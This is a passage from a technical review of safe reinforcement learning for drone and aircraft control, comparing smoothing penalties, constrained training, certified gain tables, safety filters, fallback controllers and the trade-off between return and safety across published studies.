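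The smooth policies also took a lot of computation to train. The population of 50 needed five million steps, compared with one million for TD3 or the population of 10. Training time grows in proportion to population size, so a run that took about 200 minutes with the smaller population would take nearly 17 hours with the larger one. TD3 with CAPS achieved a similar return with far less computation, although its commands were not as smooth.

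### Later work on the same aircraft

Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026) later tried to handle faults by letting a single policy adapt in flight. *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, a Delft master's thesis that van Kampen supervised, used the same Citation model at the same speed and altitude but did not test SERL.

Each of the study's hybrid controllers combines a policy trained in simulation, which stays fixed, with a single layer that converts the policy's output into the final command and keeps learning during flight. At every step, a program estimates how the aircraft currently responds to its controls and adjusts this layer to reduce the tracking error, so the layer adapts when a fault changes the response.

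Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia compared three ways of training the fixed part, including SAC and RUN-DSAC. RUN-DSAC, which Homola, Li and van Kampen introduced in 2025, predicts the spread of possible returns as well as their average. It rates an action by Q + μσ, where Q is the expected return, σ is its standard deviation and μ sets how uncertainty affects the rating. The thesis used a positive μ, which favours actions with uncertain outcomes. The resulting policy still moved the controls more smoothly than the SAC policy.

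The controllers flew 30-second flights with eight random seeds. Some of the average tracking errors, as percentages, were:

| Controller | Nominal | Elevator limited to 2.5° | Rudder jammed | Tail 30% less effective | Icing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed | 6.3 | 8.6 | 71.8 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| RUN-DSAC, fixed | 8.3 | 9.7 | 67.1 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| SAC, adapting | 2.2 | 6.8 | 35.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| RUN-DSAC, adapting | 2.6 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

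Adaptation reduced the error in every column, by about two-thirds in nominal flight. No controller could remove the sideslip caused by the jammed rudder, but the adapting ones kept much better control of pitch and roll. These results make in-flight adaptation a serious alternative to choosing a separate champion for each fault. They don't show that it beats SERL, because the two studies used different flights and scaled errors differently.

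Adaptation also made control rougher, mostly in the first seconds while the new layer was learning. On tracking error alone, the adapting SAC controller was the best choice for nominal flight, the weakened tail and icing. But with the weakened tail, it made large, rapid movements of all three control surfaces throughout the flight. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia prefers the adapting RUN-DSAC controller as a compromise between accuracy and smoothness. The choice is reasonable, but it relies on reading plots of the commands because the comparison includes no smoothness scores.

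The thesis's research paper does not give crash rates either. It reports that runs in which the aircraft diverged were recorded separately, but does not give their number. If the averages exclude those runs, a controller that often lost control could still have a low error.

The icing test also shows that tracking error can stay low while a danger develops. The adapting RUN-DSAC controller's error was 2.9%, barely above its nominal 2.6%, but the iced aircraft steadily lost speed and then height. The controller could hold the commanded attitude for a while, but it had no control over thrust, and the aircraft needed more thrust to overcome the extra drag.

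## The case for making every candidate safe

If training cannot produce an unsafe policy, or if dangerous commands cannot reach the actuators, an engineer can safely fly the policy with the highest return. On this view, engineers establish safety once for a whole class of controllers instead of measuring it for each candidate. The guarantee still holds when they retrain with a new seed or reward, and it covers rare conditions that test flights missed. It can also protect the vehicle during training. The reward can then describe only the task, so engineers don't have to decide how heavily to penalize a crash relative to the reward for passing a racing gate.

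Methods of this kind offer very different levels of protection. Some only make rough control less likely, and some limit the average amount of harm. The strongest come with a proof, which applies only when its assumptions hold.

### Training smoother policies

CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness) is the method that Gavra and van Kampen added to their TD3 policy. Mysore and colleagues, of Boston University, introduced it in 2021. It subtracts two penalties from the objective that the training program uses to adjust the policy:

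J − λ_T ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̃ₜ)‖

J is the algorithm's usual objective, π(s) is the policy's command in state s, and λ_T and λ_S are the weights of two penalty terms, which the program averages over recorded states. The temporal term, weighted by λ_T, penalises differences between the commands at successive steps. The spatial term, weighted by λ_S, penalises differences between the command in a state and the command in s̃ₜ, a copy of that state with small random changes. This discourages the policy from turning sensor noise into movement. For example, a policy that commands 5° of elevator for each degree of pitch error turns 0.1° of noise into 0.5° of elevator movement, and the spatial term favours a lower ratio.

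These terms act on the policy directly, whereas a smoothness penalty in the reward influences it only through the critic's predictions. They also leave the reward unchanged, so engineers can use return to compare policies trained with different amounts of smoothing.

The method came out of several years of work on drones. In 2019, Koch, Mancuso and colleagues, also at Boston University, published a study of attitude controllers trained in simulation. Mysore and colleagues then tested CAPS on a real quadrotor. Training consistently produced controllers that were fit to fly, and power consumption fell by almost 80%, which is good evidence that smoothness affects the hardware.

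But CAPS gives no guarantee. Engineers still have to find its weights by trial, and a policy can fly very smoothly into the ground.

### Limiting the average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the training program a safety limit as well as a reward. The simulator records a cost separately from the reward, such as 1 for a crash or the number of seconds spent outside the flight envelope. The program then tries to solve:

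maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the return of an episode, C is its total cost, d is the limit, and E means the average over all possible episodes. The usual method combines these into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

The program alternates between improving the policy for the current penalty weight λ and adjusting the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d))

The constant η sets the size of each adjustment to the weight λ, which rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. At any fixed λ, this is the same as subtracting λ per unit of cost from the reward. But here the engineer sets the limit in physical units, and the program searches for the matching λ.

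Like any limit on an average, this one allows some very bad flights, but it restricts how many. Because costs are never negative, an average of at most d means that at most a fraction d/k of flights can have a cost of k or more. With a limit of one second outside the envelope, up to 5% of flights could spend 20 seconds outside it. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the limit is the permitted crash rate. But if the limit is zero, the average cost can never fall below it, so λ can only rise, and a few early crashes can leave the policy too conservative to do its task.

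Trained policies may also fail to meet the limit. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* compared several methods on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a vertical loop below a 3-metre ceiling, even though the planned loop reached 3.5 metres. Each method produced ten policies, and each policy flew 1,000 episodes. SAC with a Lagrangian stayed below the ceiling in 58.6% of episodes. Constrained policy optimization, which restricts each update so that the expected cost stays near its limit, did so in 70.0%.

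SAC with a fixed, heavy penalty in the reward stayed below the ceiling in 99.9% of episodes, and its worst breach was 4 millimetres. The worst breaches of the two constrained methods were 1.79 and 2.41 metres. The test was harsh on those methods because they target an average, while a single breach was enough to fail an episode. Still, a well-chosen fixed penalty weight did much better than methods designed to remove the need to choose one. Safety also varied widely between seeds of the constrained methods, so an engineer using them would have gained a lot by measuring each policy's safety.

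Constrained training did better in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026), which assigned a cost of 1 to each episode that failed to reach its goal. Policies from late in training reached the goal in all 100 trials when balancing a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart and steering an underwater vehicle. An early pendulum policy from the same kind of training never reached the goal, so a particular checkpoint may be far from meeting the cost limit that training aims for.

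Risk-sensitive training replaces the average with a measure of the worst outcomes. A common choice is conditional value at risk, the average outcome over the worst fraction α of flights. In the earlier example, a policy spends 20 seconds outside the envelope on one flight in 25. Its average over the worst 10% of flights is 8 seconds, so a one-second limit on this measure would reject it. Chow and colleagues described training under limits of this kind in 2017.

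Limiting the conditional value at risk helps when costs vary in size, but it adds little when the only cost is a crash. For a policy with crash rate p, the conditional value at risk is p/α when p is below α, so limiting it to 0.1 with α = 10% is the same as limiting the crash rate to 1%. Conditional value at risk is also harder to estimate than an average, because only the worst flights contribute.

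### Letting the policy choose only among stable controllers

A stronger approach is to stop the policy from controlling the motors directly. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (April 2026) trained a network to adjust an ordinary quadcopter controller by choosing sets of gains from a fixed table. Gains are the numbers that determine how strongly the controller reacts to each error. Every set in the table stabilises the drone when used on its own.

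The simulated 1.5-kilogram drone had to follow a five-second path and then hover for five seconds. Tsai and colleagues tested four rules for choosing the gains, with 40 flights each:

| Rule | Average return | Average gain switches | Largest pitch angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's preferred gains | −1,873 | 27 | 18.0° |
| 10% random choices | −1,914 | 206 | 18.0° |
| 30% random choices | −2,143 | 515 | 18.3° |
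| All random choices | −2,353 | 987 | 18.8° |

No flight ended unsafely under any rule. Return and switching changed a lot, but the largest pitch angle hardly changed. Part of the fall in return comes from the switching itself, because the reward subtracts points for each switch. These results fit the third view, in which learning improves performance and even a policy that has learned nothing remains safe.

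The stronger claim rests on the proof, because the flights alone don't show that the table was responsible. Tsai and colleagues included no unrestricted policy for comparison, and 40 flights without a failure cannot rule out a crash rate of several per cent.

### The proof and the gap in it

The proof describes the drone's tracking error as a list z of 14 numbers: the errors in position, velocity, acceleration and jerk along three axes, plus the yaw angle and its rate of change. The controller uses a model of the drone to cancel its nonlinear behaviour. With a fixed set of gains k, the error then follows a linear equation:

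dz/dt = A_k z − B q(t)

Here q is the fourth derivative of the planned position, which measures how abruptly the path changes. The matrix A_k depends on the gains, and B determines how q affects the error. The gains are stable if the error dies out when q is zero.

For each stable set of gains, there is a Lyapunov function, a single number that acts like the energy stored in the error:

V_k(z) = zᵀ P_k z

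The matrix P_k sets how much each error contributes. If q never exceeds q_max, this number changes at a rate of at most:

dV_k/dt ≤ −α‖z‖² + β q_max²

The constants α and β are positive. When the error is large, the first term outweighs the second and V_k falls. The engineer can therefore choose a value ρ high enough that V_k doesn't rise anywhere on the boundary V_k = ρ. An error that starts inside this boundary can never cross it, which makes the region inside forward invariant.

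Tsai and colleagues claim that this makes every sequence of choices safe, but the proof covers only one fixed set of gains at a time. Each set has its own P_k and therefore its own region. Suppose x is a position error, y is a speed error, and two controllers have the Lyapunov functions:

V₁ = x² + 4y² and V₂ = 4x² + y²

Switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable. At x = 2 and y = 0, V₁ is 4 and V₂ is 16. If the drone switches to the second controller, keeping V₂ at or below 16 allows y to reach 4. At that point V₁ is 64, so switching back to the first controller allows x to reach 8. The guaranteed limit on the position error has grown from 2 to 8, even though neither controller has increased its own Lyapunov function.

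A standard remedy is to require the drone to keep each set of gains for a minimum time, so that the error shrinks before the next switch. The study mentions such a rule, but it evidently did not apply in the random test. Choosing at random among 81 sets at each of the 1,000 time steps would give about 987 switches, which is the number reported.

In September 2026, the same group closed this gap. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, required one matrix P to work for all 81 sets of gains:

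A_kᵀ P + P A_k ≤ −Q for every k

Q is a positive definite matrix, and the inequality means that when q is zero, the error's energy falls at a guaranteed minimum rate under every controller. Because all the controllers share the same V, switching between them does not change its value. The drone can therefore switch at any moment, in any order, and stay inside the region. This guarantee holds for a random policy during training as well as for the final one.

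### What the shared certificate covers

The September proof assumes that the drone matches its model exactly, that the motors never reach their limits and that the calculation that cancels the nonlinear behaviour always has a solution. Tsai and colleagues also state that "safe" means only that the tracking errors stay within set bounds, so the proof does not show that the drone will avoid collisions.

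They tested the certificate near its edge by starting flights with V at up to 90% of the permitted value. In 700 flights under fixed, learned and random choices, V never exceeded the permitted value. This test was more demanding than the main experiment, where flights began with V at no more than about 0.1% of that value.

They also trained a network on a wider range of gains for which their program found no shared certificate, although every set of gains was stable on its own. In normal conditions, this network and the certified one each completed 200 flights without a failure. When the sensor readings were delayed by 60 milliseconds, the certified controllers stayed safe in every flight, while the uncertified network stayed safe in only 2%. The uncertified network still reached the target by its deadline in 81.5% of the delayed flights, so most of them succeeded at first and became unsafe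 later.

This result favours the certified gains, but it does not show that the certificate caused the difference. The uncertified table included more aggressive gains, and aggressive feedback generally tolerates delay poorly because it reacts strongly to old information. A fairer comparison would use two tables of equally aggressive gains, only one of which had a shared certificate. Tsai and colleagues do not claim that the certificate covers delay, and none of the controllers stayed safe with a delay of 100 milliseconds.

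The restriction left some room for learning. The learned policy had an average hovering error of 10.9 millimetres, compared with 13.3 millimetres for one fixed set of gains from the middle of the table. But in a wind of 2 metres per second, it missed the arrival deadline in 18% of flights, while the fixed controller never missed it. Choosing the policy by its performance in calm air did not reduce safety here, but it did make the policy less reliable at the task in wind.

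### Adding a corrective controller

Other methods let the policy issue commands directly and add a second controller to correct them. One option is sliding-mode control, a classical method that combines the errors into a single number s, chosen so that the errors die out if s stays at zero. In simplified form, the controller pushes s towards zero like this:

ds/dt = δ − K·sign(s)

Here δ includes disturbances and any mistake in the policy's command, and sign(s) is 1 or −1. If |δ| never exceeds D and K is larger than D, s reaches zero within |s₀|/(K − D) seconds, where s₀ is its starting value. This holds for any policy whose mistakes stay within the assumed bound.

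Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, applied this idea to a simulated F-18 recovering from a spin, a task where an earlier policy by Sayyed and colleagues chattered. A PPO policy supplies the main command, within a set bound, and a sliding-mode controller adds a correction. They report that the combination oscillated less than either controller alone and brought the aircraft to the target attitude with a small final error from 1,000 random starting conditions. The correction also stabilised the early part of the recovery when the policy was only partly trained, which supports the claim that candidates need not all be good.

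The guarantee depends on knowing D in advance, and it is hard to bound a network's worst mistake over every state an aircraft can enter. The control surfaces also have limited travel, so if the policy uses most of it, little may be left for the correction.

Sliding-mode control is known to cause chattering, because the correction reverses each time s crosses zero. The usual fix is to change the correction gradually when s is small, but this can leave a small error. An engineer who adds this controller for safety therefore still has to measure smoothness.

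### Filtering dangerous commands

A safety filter leaves acceptable commands alone and replaces dangerous ones. The filter in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* works by keeping an escape route open. The engineer first proves that a simple linear controller can hold the drone safely within a small region around steady flight. A backup policy then learns to bring the drone into that region within a fixed time without breaking the safety limit. During flight, the filter repeatedly simulates this escape from the current state and solves:

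minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² subject to u keeping the escape available

The policy proposes π(x), and the drone carries out u, the command nearest to π(x) that meets the condition. Nobody has to prove that the backup policy always works, because the present state is safe if the simulated escape succeeds. A poor backup policy makes the filter more cautious because the escape succeeds from fewer states.

The ceiling test shows how much this caution can matter. All four of the filtered methods stayed below the ceiling in every episode, but their tracking differed greatly:

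| Filter | Typical position error |
|---|---|
| Barrier function | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 1.99 m |
| Escape filter with a hand-designed backup | 1.34 m |
| Escape filter with a learned backup | 0.59 m |

The barrier-function filter was restrictive partly because it could avoid the ceiling only by changing the thrust, whereas a drone can also rotate. Model predictive shielding switches to a backup controller when the proposed command would leave no safe recovery. The learned backup could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, so the filter needed to intervene less often. Over-caution therefore comes partly from the particular filter used. But three of the four filters tracked the loop less accurately than the unfiltered SAC policy with a heavy penalty, whose error was 1.14 metres.

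In this method, the policy trains with the filter in place. In the study, removing the filter after training reduced the share of safe episodes to zero, because the policy had learned to rely on it. Adding the filter only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41% to 45% worse. An engineer therefore has to rank each policy together with its filter. If they ranked the policies alone, they could pick one that the filter constantly overrides.

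Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig studied the same problem in 2024 in simulation and on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor. They examined three changes to training: filtering the policy's commands, penalising the policy when the filter corrects them, and starting episodes only from states where the filter can guarantee safety. Training with the filter improved performance because the policy learned to account for the corrections.

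Filters can also cause chattering. Many make the smallest possible change to the next command without accounting for the one after it, so near a limit the policy keeps steering towards the boundary and the filter keeps pushing back. In an earlier Crazyflie study (2023), Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduced chattering by more than a factor of four by making the filter account for its corrections over several future steps. This requires more computation at each step.

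Model error is harder to handle, because the filter relies on its own predictions. If the true height can differ from the prediction by up to 20 centimetres, a filter with a 3-metre ceiling can allow a collision. The engineer can set the filter's ceiling at 2.8 metres, but this gives up usable space and protects the drone only if 20 centimetres is the largest error. Any guarantee against model error therefore makes the filter more cautious. The ceiling study assumes an exact model and includes no hardware test.

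### Switching to a fallback controller

Sometimes an engineer already has a slow or inefficient controller that reliably completes the task. Malaniya and colleagues use such a controller as a fallback for a trained policy in a program they call CALF-Wrapper. At each step, the program uses the policy if the critic's predicted return exceeds the previous record by at least a fixed amount ν. Otherwise, it usually uses the fallback but sometimes randomly selects the policy, with a probability that shrinks over time.

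The program caps the critic's prediction at v_max, so if the first prediction is v₀, the prediction can reach a new high at most (v_max − v₀)/ν times. The random chances also run out eventually. From then on, the fallback is in control, and it reaches the goal from wherever the policy has left the system.

This works with any trained policy and needs no model of the vehicle, but the guarantee may take far longer than an episode to apply. In the pendulum task, v_max is 0 and ν is 0.0155. If the critic starts at −100, the policy could take control about 6,450 times before the records run out, while an episode lasts 200 steps. The practical case therefore rests on tests. Some of the results, from 100 trials with the best-trained of three pendulum policies, were:

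| Controller | Reached the goal | Average return | Steps under fallback control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 77% | −341 | 0% |
| Fallback alone | 100% | −373 | 100% |
| Wrapper, "Guarded" | 100% | −203 | 85% |
| Wrapper, "Balanced" | 100% | −220 | 74% |
| Wrapper, "Almost Open" | 84% | −306 | 60% |

Four of the six wrapper settings reached the goal every time. The fallback also did so on its own, so the wrapper's benefit was to improve return without losing reliability. At its best settings, it achieved a higher return than either controller alone.

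An engineer still has to choose the settings, and return is a poor guide. In a task where a robot collects treasure before driving to its goal, the "Balanced" setting had an average return of 34.3 and reached the goal in 98% of trials. A setting that gave the policy more control had a return of 34.0 but reached the goal in 6%. "Moderate", a more cautious setting, reached it every time, but its return was 0.01 lower than "Balanced". Choosing by return would therefore have favored "Balanced" over the more reliable "Moderate". The long-run guarantee applies to all of these settings, but they were not equally reliable within an episode.

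### Hazards outside the safe set

Every guarantee concerns a set of states that someone has specified. In the quadrotor loop test, the set includes every state in which the drone is at or below 3 metres. It sets no minimum height, so a drone that fell to the ground would still count as safe. The CALF-Wrapper guarantee concerns only reaching the goal, and Malaniya and colleagues state that it does not prevent constraint violations on the way. With a poorly trained policy, one cautious setting brought the underwater vehicle to its exit in every trial, but its average return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback. The task penalises crossing a contaminated area, so the vehicle may well have taken a worse route to the exit.

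Engineers can account for a hazard once they know about it. When *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* added a wall on each side of the loop, every episode stayed within all three limits. Position error rose from 0.59 to 0.74 metres, and the time per decision rose from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor. Both increases are modest, although a small drone's computer would take longer to make each decision.

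A safety guarantee does not cover a hazard that nobody has thought of. An aircraft with a perfect guarantee on pitch and roll can still lose speed through icing, as Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia's did while holding its commanded attitude. Test flights can expose such a problem if they include icing and somebody records the speed. Besides relying on the certificate, Tsai and colleagues chose which trained checkpoints to keep by comparing physical safety first, then the rate of meeting deadlines, then hovering error, and finally the remaining cost.

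## Whether reward and safety rank policies differently, and what safety costs

Studies that report both reward and safety suggest that the two measures usually rank policies alike when the candidates range from bad to good. They often rank the best candidates differently, though, and those are the ones an engineer has to choose between. The reward given up for safety ranges from nothing to almost half, but some of the larger losses have more to do with how researchers set up the comparison than with safety.

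### Three patterns and how to recognise them

Suppose an engineer accepts a crash rate of at most d. The price of that limit is the return it gives up:

price(d) = J_max − J(d)

J_max is the highest average return of any candidate, and J(d) is the highest average return among candidates with a crash rate of at most d.

Safety and reward may rise together, in which case even the strictest safety limit does not reduce return. They may conflict only near the highest achievable return. A racing drone that is learning to steer gets faster and crashes less at the same time, but once it steers well, it can gain more speed only by passing closer to the gates. Giving up the last few per cent of return then prevents most of the crashes. Safety and reward may also conflict throughout. A drone searching a forest sees more the lower it flies, so every tightening of the safety limit loses a substantial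 amount of return.

A plot of return against crash rate for all the candidates can make return and safety appear to agree closely even if they conflict among the top ten policies. This happens when the plot includes many half-trained policies, which have low returns largely because they crash. To tell whether return and safety rise together all the way, the engineer has to look at the top candidates alone. If the two conflicted throughout, the safer policies would have lower returns even among mediocre candidates.

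Many studies compare two training methods instead of many candidate policies from one method. The difference in return then shows how much return was given up for safety only if the researchers trained and tuned both methods equally well.

### Policies with equal returns and unequal stability

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) looked for a difference between policies that isn't visible in their return. They studied the return landscape, the function R(θ) that maps a policy's weights θ to its return. A small change to the weights barely affects return where the landscape is smooth, but can make a walking robot fall over where it is rough.

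They took 600 policies for simulated walking robots, from ten checkpoints in each of twenty runs of TD3, SAC and PPO. To each policy they applied one ordinary training update, ran the updated policy for 1,000 steps and recorded its return. They then went back to the original policy and repeated this with a different random batch of training data, 1,000 times in all. The simulator and the policies were deterministic, so differences in return came only from the updates. To measure how often an update ruined a policy, they used the left-tail probability:

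LTP = P( 0 ≤ Y < ½ · mode(Y) )

Y is the return after one update, and mode(Y) is its most common value. If most updated versions of a policy have returns of about 4,000, the policy's left-tail probability is the share with returns below 2,000.

Policies with similar average returns had very different left-tail probabilities, and for many policies up to about 10% of updates caused a collapse. For example, two policies for a one-legged hopping robot had similar returns. One hopped with a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed after an update. The other stayed upright and was very stable, though it could be slower.

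Rahn and colleagues also compared successful and failing runs from the same neighbourhood. Both usually earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing robot made a sudden misstep. This ended the episode for the two-legged walker. Another robot got stuck in a position that earned almost nothing, though it sometimes recovered. The weaker policies therefore did worse because of a sudden failure that the original run happened to avoid, rather than because they were slightly worse at every step.

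When policies have equal returns, choosing the more stable one sacrifices no return. But the stability test changes the policy's weights, which an engineer normally freezes before deployment. Rahn and colleagues suggest only that a stable policy may also cope better with other disturbances. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns language models, restates a proof by Lee and Yoon (2025) that supports part of this idea. They show that, under certain smoothness assumptions, a policy at a flat maximum of return also tolerates small changes to its actions. The proof does not directly cover gusts, because a gust changes the aircraft's motion rather than the policy's command. Testing the policy against gusts in the simulator is simpler than inferring its resistance to them from the weights.

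The landscape can also help repair a policy. When Rahn and colleagues blended the weights of two policies from the same run, the blends rarely collapsed, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated the two, whereas blends of policies from different runs often did. This suggested that a stable version of an unstable policy might be easy to reach, so they continued training with TD3 but checked each update before accepting it. To do this, they sampled further updates from the old and new policies and compared the average of the worst returns. After forty updates, this method had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 had, but each check requires many extra simulations.

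Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried to get the same stability more cheaply. They trained the critic to predict the whole distribution of returns and penalised states where that distribution had high kurtosis, meaning unusually frequent extreme outcomes. The standard deviation of return after a single update, averaged over ten seeds, was:

| Robot | PPO | PPO with rejected updates | PPO with kurtosis penalty |
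|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker | 799 | 643 | 196 |
| Half-cheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |

On the first three robots, the penalty narrowed the spread by between 27% and 75% with little change in return. On the half-cheetah, it widened the spread by 56%. Jabs and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary critic, whose predictions already tracked the spread best on that robot, but four tasks are too few to confirm the explanation.

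They also tested a penalty on skewness, which measures whether a distribution has a longer tail on one side. As printed, the formula subtracts the signed skewness. A long tail of bad outcomes has negative skewness, so the formula would favour the states it should discourage. The kurtosis penalty doesn't have this problem, but it penalises unusually good outcomes as much as bad ones.

Any measure of this kind also depends on the thresholds the researcher chooses. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how far a policy's weights can move before it stops solving its task. Policies trained by an evolution strategy tolerated larger changes than PPO policies, but the ratio ranged from 2.2 to 5.7 depending on the thresholds, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

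### The reward given up for a proof

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) reports both reward and safety on two driving tasks and three drone tasks. Its method, VSRL, produces controllers proven to stay safe for a fixed number of steps. It divides the starting region into small boxes. For each one, it calculates a box that contains every state the vehicle could reach after each step. Training penalises any overlap between the calculated boxes and the unsafe states. If some starting states still fail, VSRL trains separate controllers for them.

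For each task, the table compares VSRL with the one of five other safe-training methods that earned the most reward. The safety column gives the share of sampled starting states from which the other method stayed safe for 500 steps. VSRL stayed safe from all the sampled states on every task.

| Task | Steps proved safe | VSRL reward | Highest other reward | Safety of that method | Change in reward with VSRL |
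|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 401 | 393 | 89.5% | +2% |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 401 | 411 | 97.5% | −2% |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 364 | 374 | 99.3% | −3% |
| 3D quadrotor | 15 | 122 | 145 | 88.3% | −16% |
| Lane following | 80 | 214 | 383 | 99.9% | −44% |

(With standard deviations over ten episodes, the 3D rewards are 122 ± 14 for VSRL and 145 ± 12 for the other method.)

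Wu and colleagues state that only lane following shows a significant loss of reward. The 2D quadrotor results are consistent with this, since chance could explain the loss with fixed obstacles over ten episodes. But the 3D quadrotor's loss is also significant, at about four times its standard error.

The 3D results suggest that reward and safety conflict only at the highest levels of safety. Among the five methods other than VSRL, PPO-PID, which adjusts its safety penalty automatically, had both the highest reward and the most safe runs, and the method with the lowest reward had the fewest. VSRL was safer than all five but earned less reward than four of them. On the vehicle-avoidance task, VSRL was best on both measures, so there was no conflict.

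In lane following, VSRL reduced reward by 44% to eliminate a failure rate of at most 0.1%. This loss probably comes more from having to prove safety than from behaving safely. The calculated boxes tend to grow with every step, so training favours controllers that keep them small and rejects others that are safe but hard to verify. The proof covers only the first 80 of 500 steps, and only the first 15 for the 3D quadrotor. The claim that the remaining steps are safe is based on tests.

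Comparison with a poor policy can also make safety measures appear to improve performance. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an unprotected PPO policy for a 2D quadrotor had a safety-violation rate of 0.94 and an average reward of −0.86. Versions with a safeguard had no violations and rewards between −0.44 and −0.27. But the unprotected policy had evidently not learned to fly, so the result is weak evidence of how a safeguard would affect a good policy's reward. Green and colleagues' racing policy was likewise faster and more reliable than a predecessor that rarely finished a lap. When the unfiltered policy was already good, as in the quadrotor test below a ceiling, most filters reduced accuracy.

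### Accuracy in difficult conditions

An engineer may also accept less accuracy in ordinary flight to get smaller errors in bad conditions. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained PPO policies to fly a simulated 4.9-kilogram model Cessna along looping paths in wind. During training, an adversary network altered the aircraft's aerodynamics within set limits and earned reward whenever the policy lost it. They trained other policies with random alterations of the same size.

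Each method produced four policies trained for 100 iterations and four trained for 500, and each policy was flown 1,000 times. An adversary trained against a different controller set the aerodynamics in these tests. Control effort is the sum of the policy's corrections to the planned commands.

| Training | Iterations | Mean path error | Maximum path error | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
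| Random | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m | 6.67 |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m | 5.16 |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m | 5.56 |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m | 5.01 |

Adversarial training gave the worst tracking after 100 iterations and the best after 500. A researcher who stopped early would have concluded that robustness has a high price, when the policies simply needed more training. (Each adversarial iteration also used about twice as much simulation, because both networks had to learn.)

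The results do not show how adversarial training affects performance in good conditions. Marquis and colleagues report no flights with undisturbed aerodynamics, and they did not test these sixteen policies under random alterations. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), a study of drones that collect data from sensors, made this kind of comparison. A policy trained to respond smoothly to errors in its inputs did slightly worse without noise and slightly better with it.

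If the published lists keep the sixteen policies in the same order, the correlation between mean and maximum path error is 0.93, so choosing a policy by average accuracy would also have limited the worst deviations. The correlation between mean error and control effort is only 0.17, and the policy with the highest effort ranked fourth on mean error.

Another policy, adversarially trained for 1,000 iterations, suggests that mean and maximum error may also diverge as performance improves. Against adversarial aerodynamics, its mean error was 2.77 metres, about a third below the average for policies trained for 500 iterations. But its maximum error averaged 8.02 metres, about a quarter above theirs, and it used more control effort. This is consistent with a conflict near the limit, although it is a single policy and the adversary may have differed between the two tests. Under random alterations,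 the policy's mean error was 2.29 metres and its maximum error 6.50 metres.

### The cost of an unnecessary emergency landing

When a supervisor can abort a flight, the designer has to set the price of safety directly. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a supervisor for a simulated six-rotor drone with an unproven autopilot. At each step, the supervisor either lets the autopilot continue or turns off the rotors and opens a parachute, which ends the mission. Its reward is:

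- 0 while the drone stays inside a box-shaped safe region around its planned path
- −α for opening the parachute
- −1 for leaving the region

The parameter α sets the balance. Suppose this is the last moment at which the parachute can help, and the drone will leave the region with probability p if it continues and q if the parachute opens. Ignoring discounting, continuing costs p on average and opening the parachute costs α + q. The supervisor should therefore open it when:

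p − q > α

With α at 0.1 and a parachute that always works, the supervisor should open the parachute when the risk exceeds 10%, because ten unnecessary landings carry the same total penalty as one departure from the region. If α is above 1, opening the parachute is never worthwhile. Earlier in the flight, waiting has some value because the supervisor can still act later, so p should be the risk that remains if it acts well from then on. Discounting also encourages waiting, because a later departure counts for less.

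When α is low, a supervisor can score well even if it makes the drone useless. In the simulated winds, the drone without a supervisor left the region on about a quarter of flights, an average penalty of 0.25 per flight. Opening the parachute at take-off on every flight gives a penalty of α per flight, so if α is below 0.25, this scores better than having no supervisor, although the drone never completes a mission. A perfect supervisor would open the parachute only on the quarter of flights that need it, for an average penalty of 0.25α.

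Lazarus and colleagues varied α and plotted how often the drone stayed inside the region against how often the parachute opened. They did the same for a rule that opens the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge. The learned supervisor consistently did better than this rule. The rule used only distance, so it treated a drone flying towards the edge the same as one flying alongside it, while the supervisor also used the drone's velocity and the wind. Better prediction therefore reduced the number of missions lost for a given level of safety. The operator still has to choose a point on the curve by setting α.

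In their early attempts, the parachute opened on every flight. Random exploration almost always triggered it at some point, so the supervisor hardly ever experienced a completed mission. They solved this by first training the supervisor on flights supervised by the distance rule. The training procedure had caused the early failures, although they made safety seem incompatible with completing a mission.

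### How much of the price comes from poor tuning

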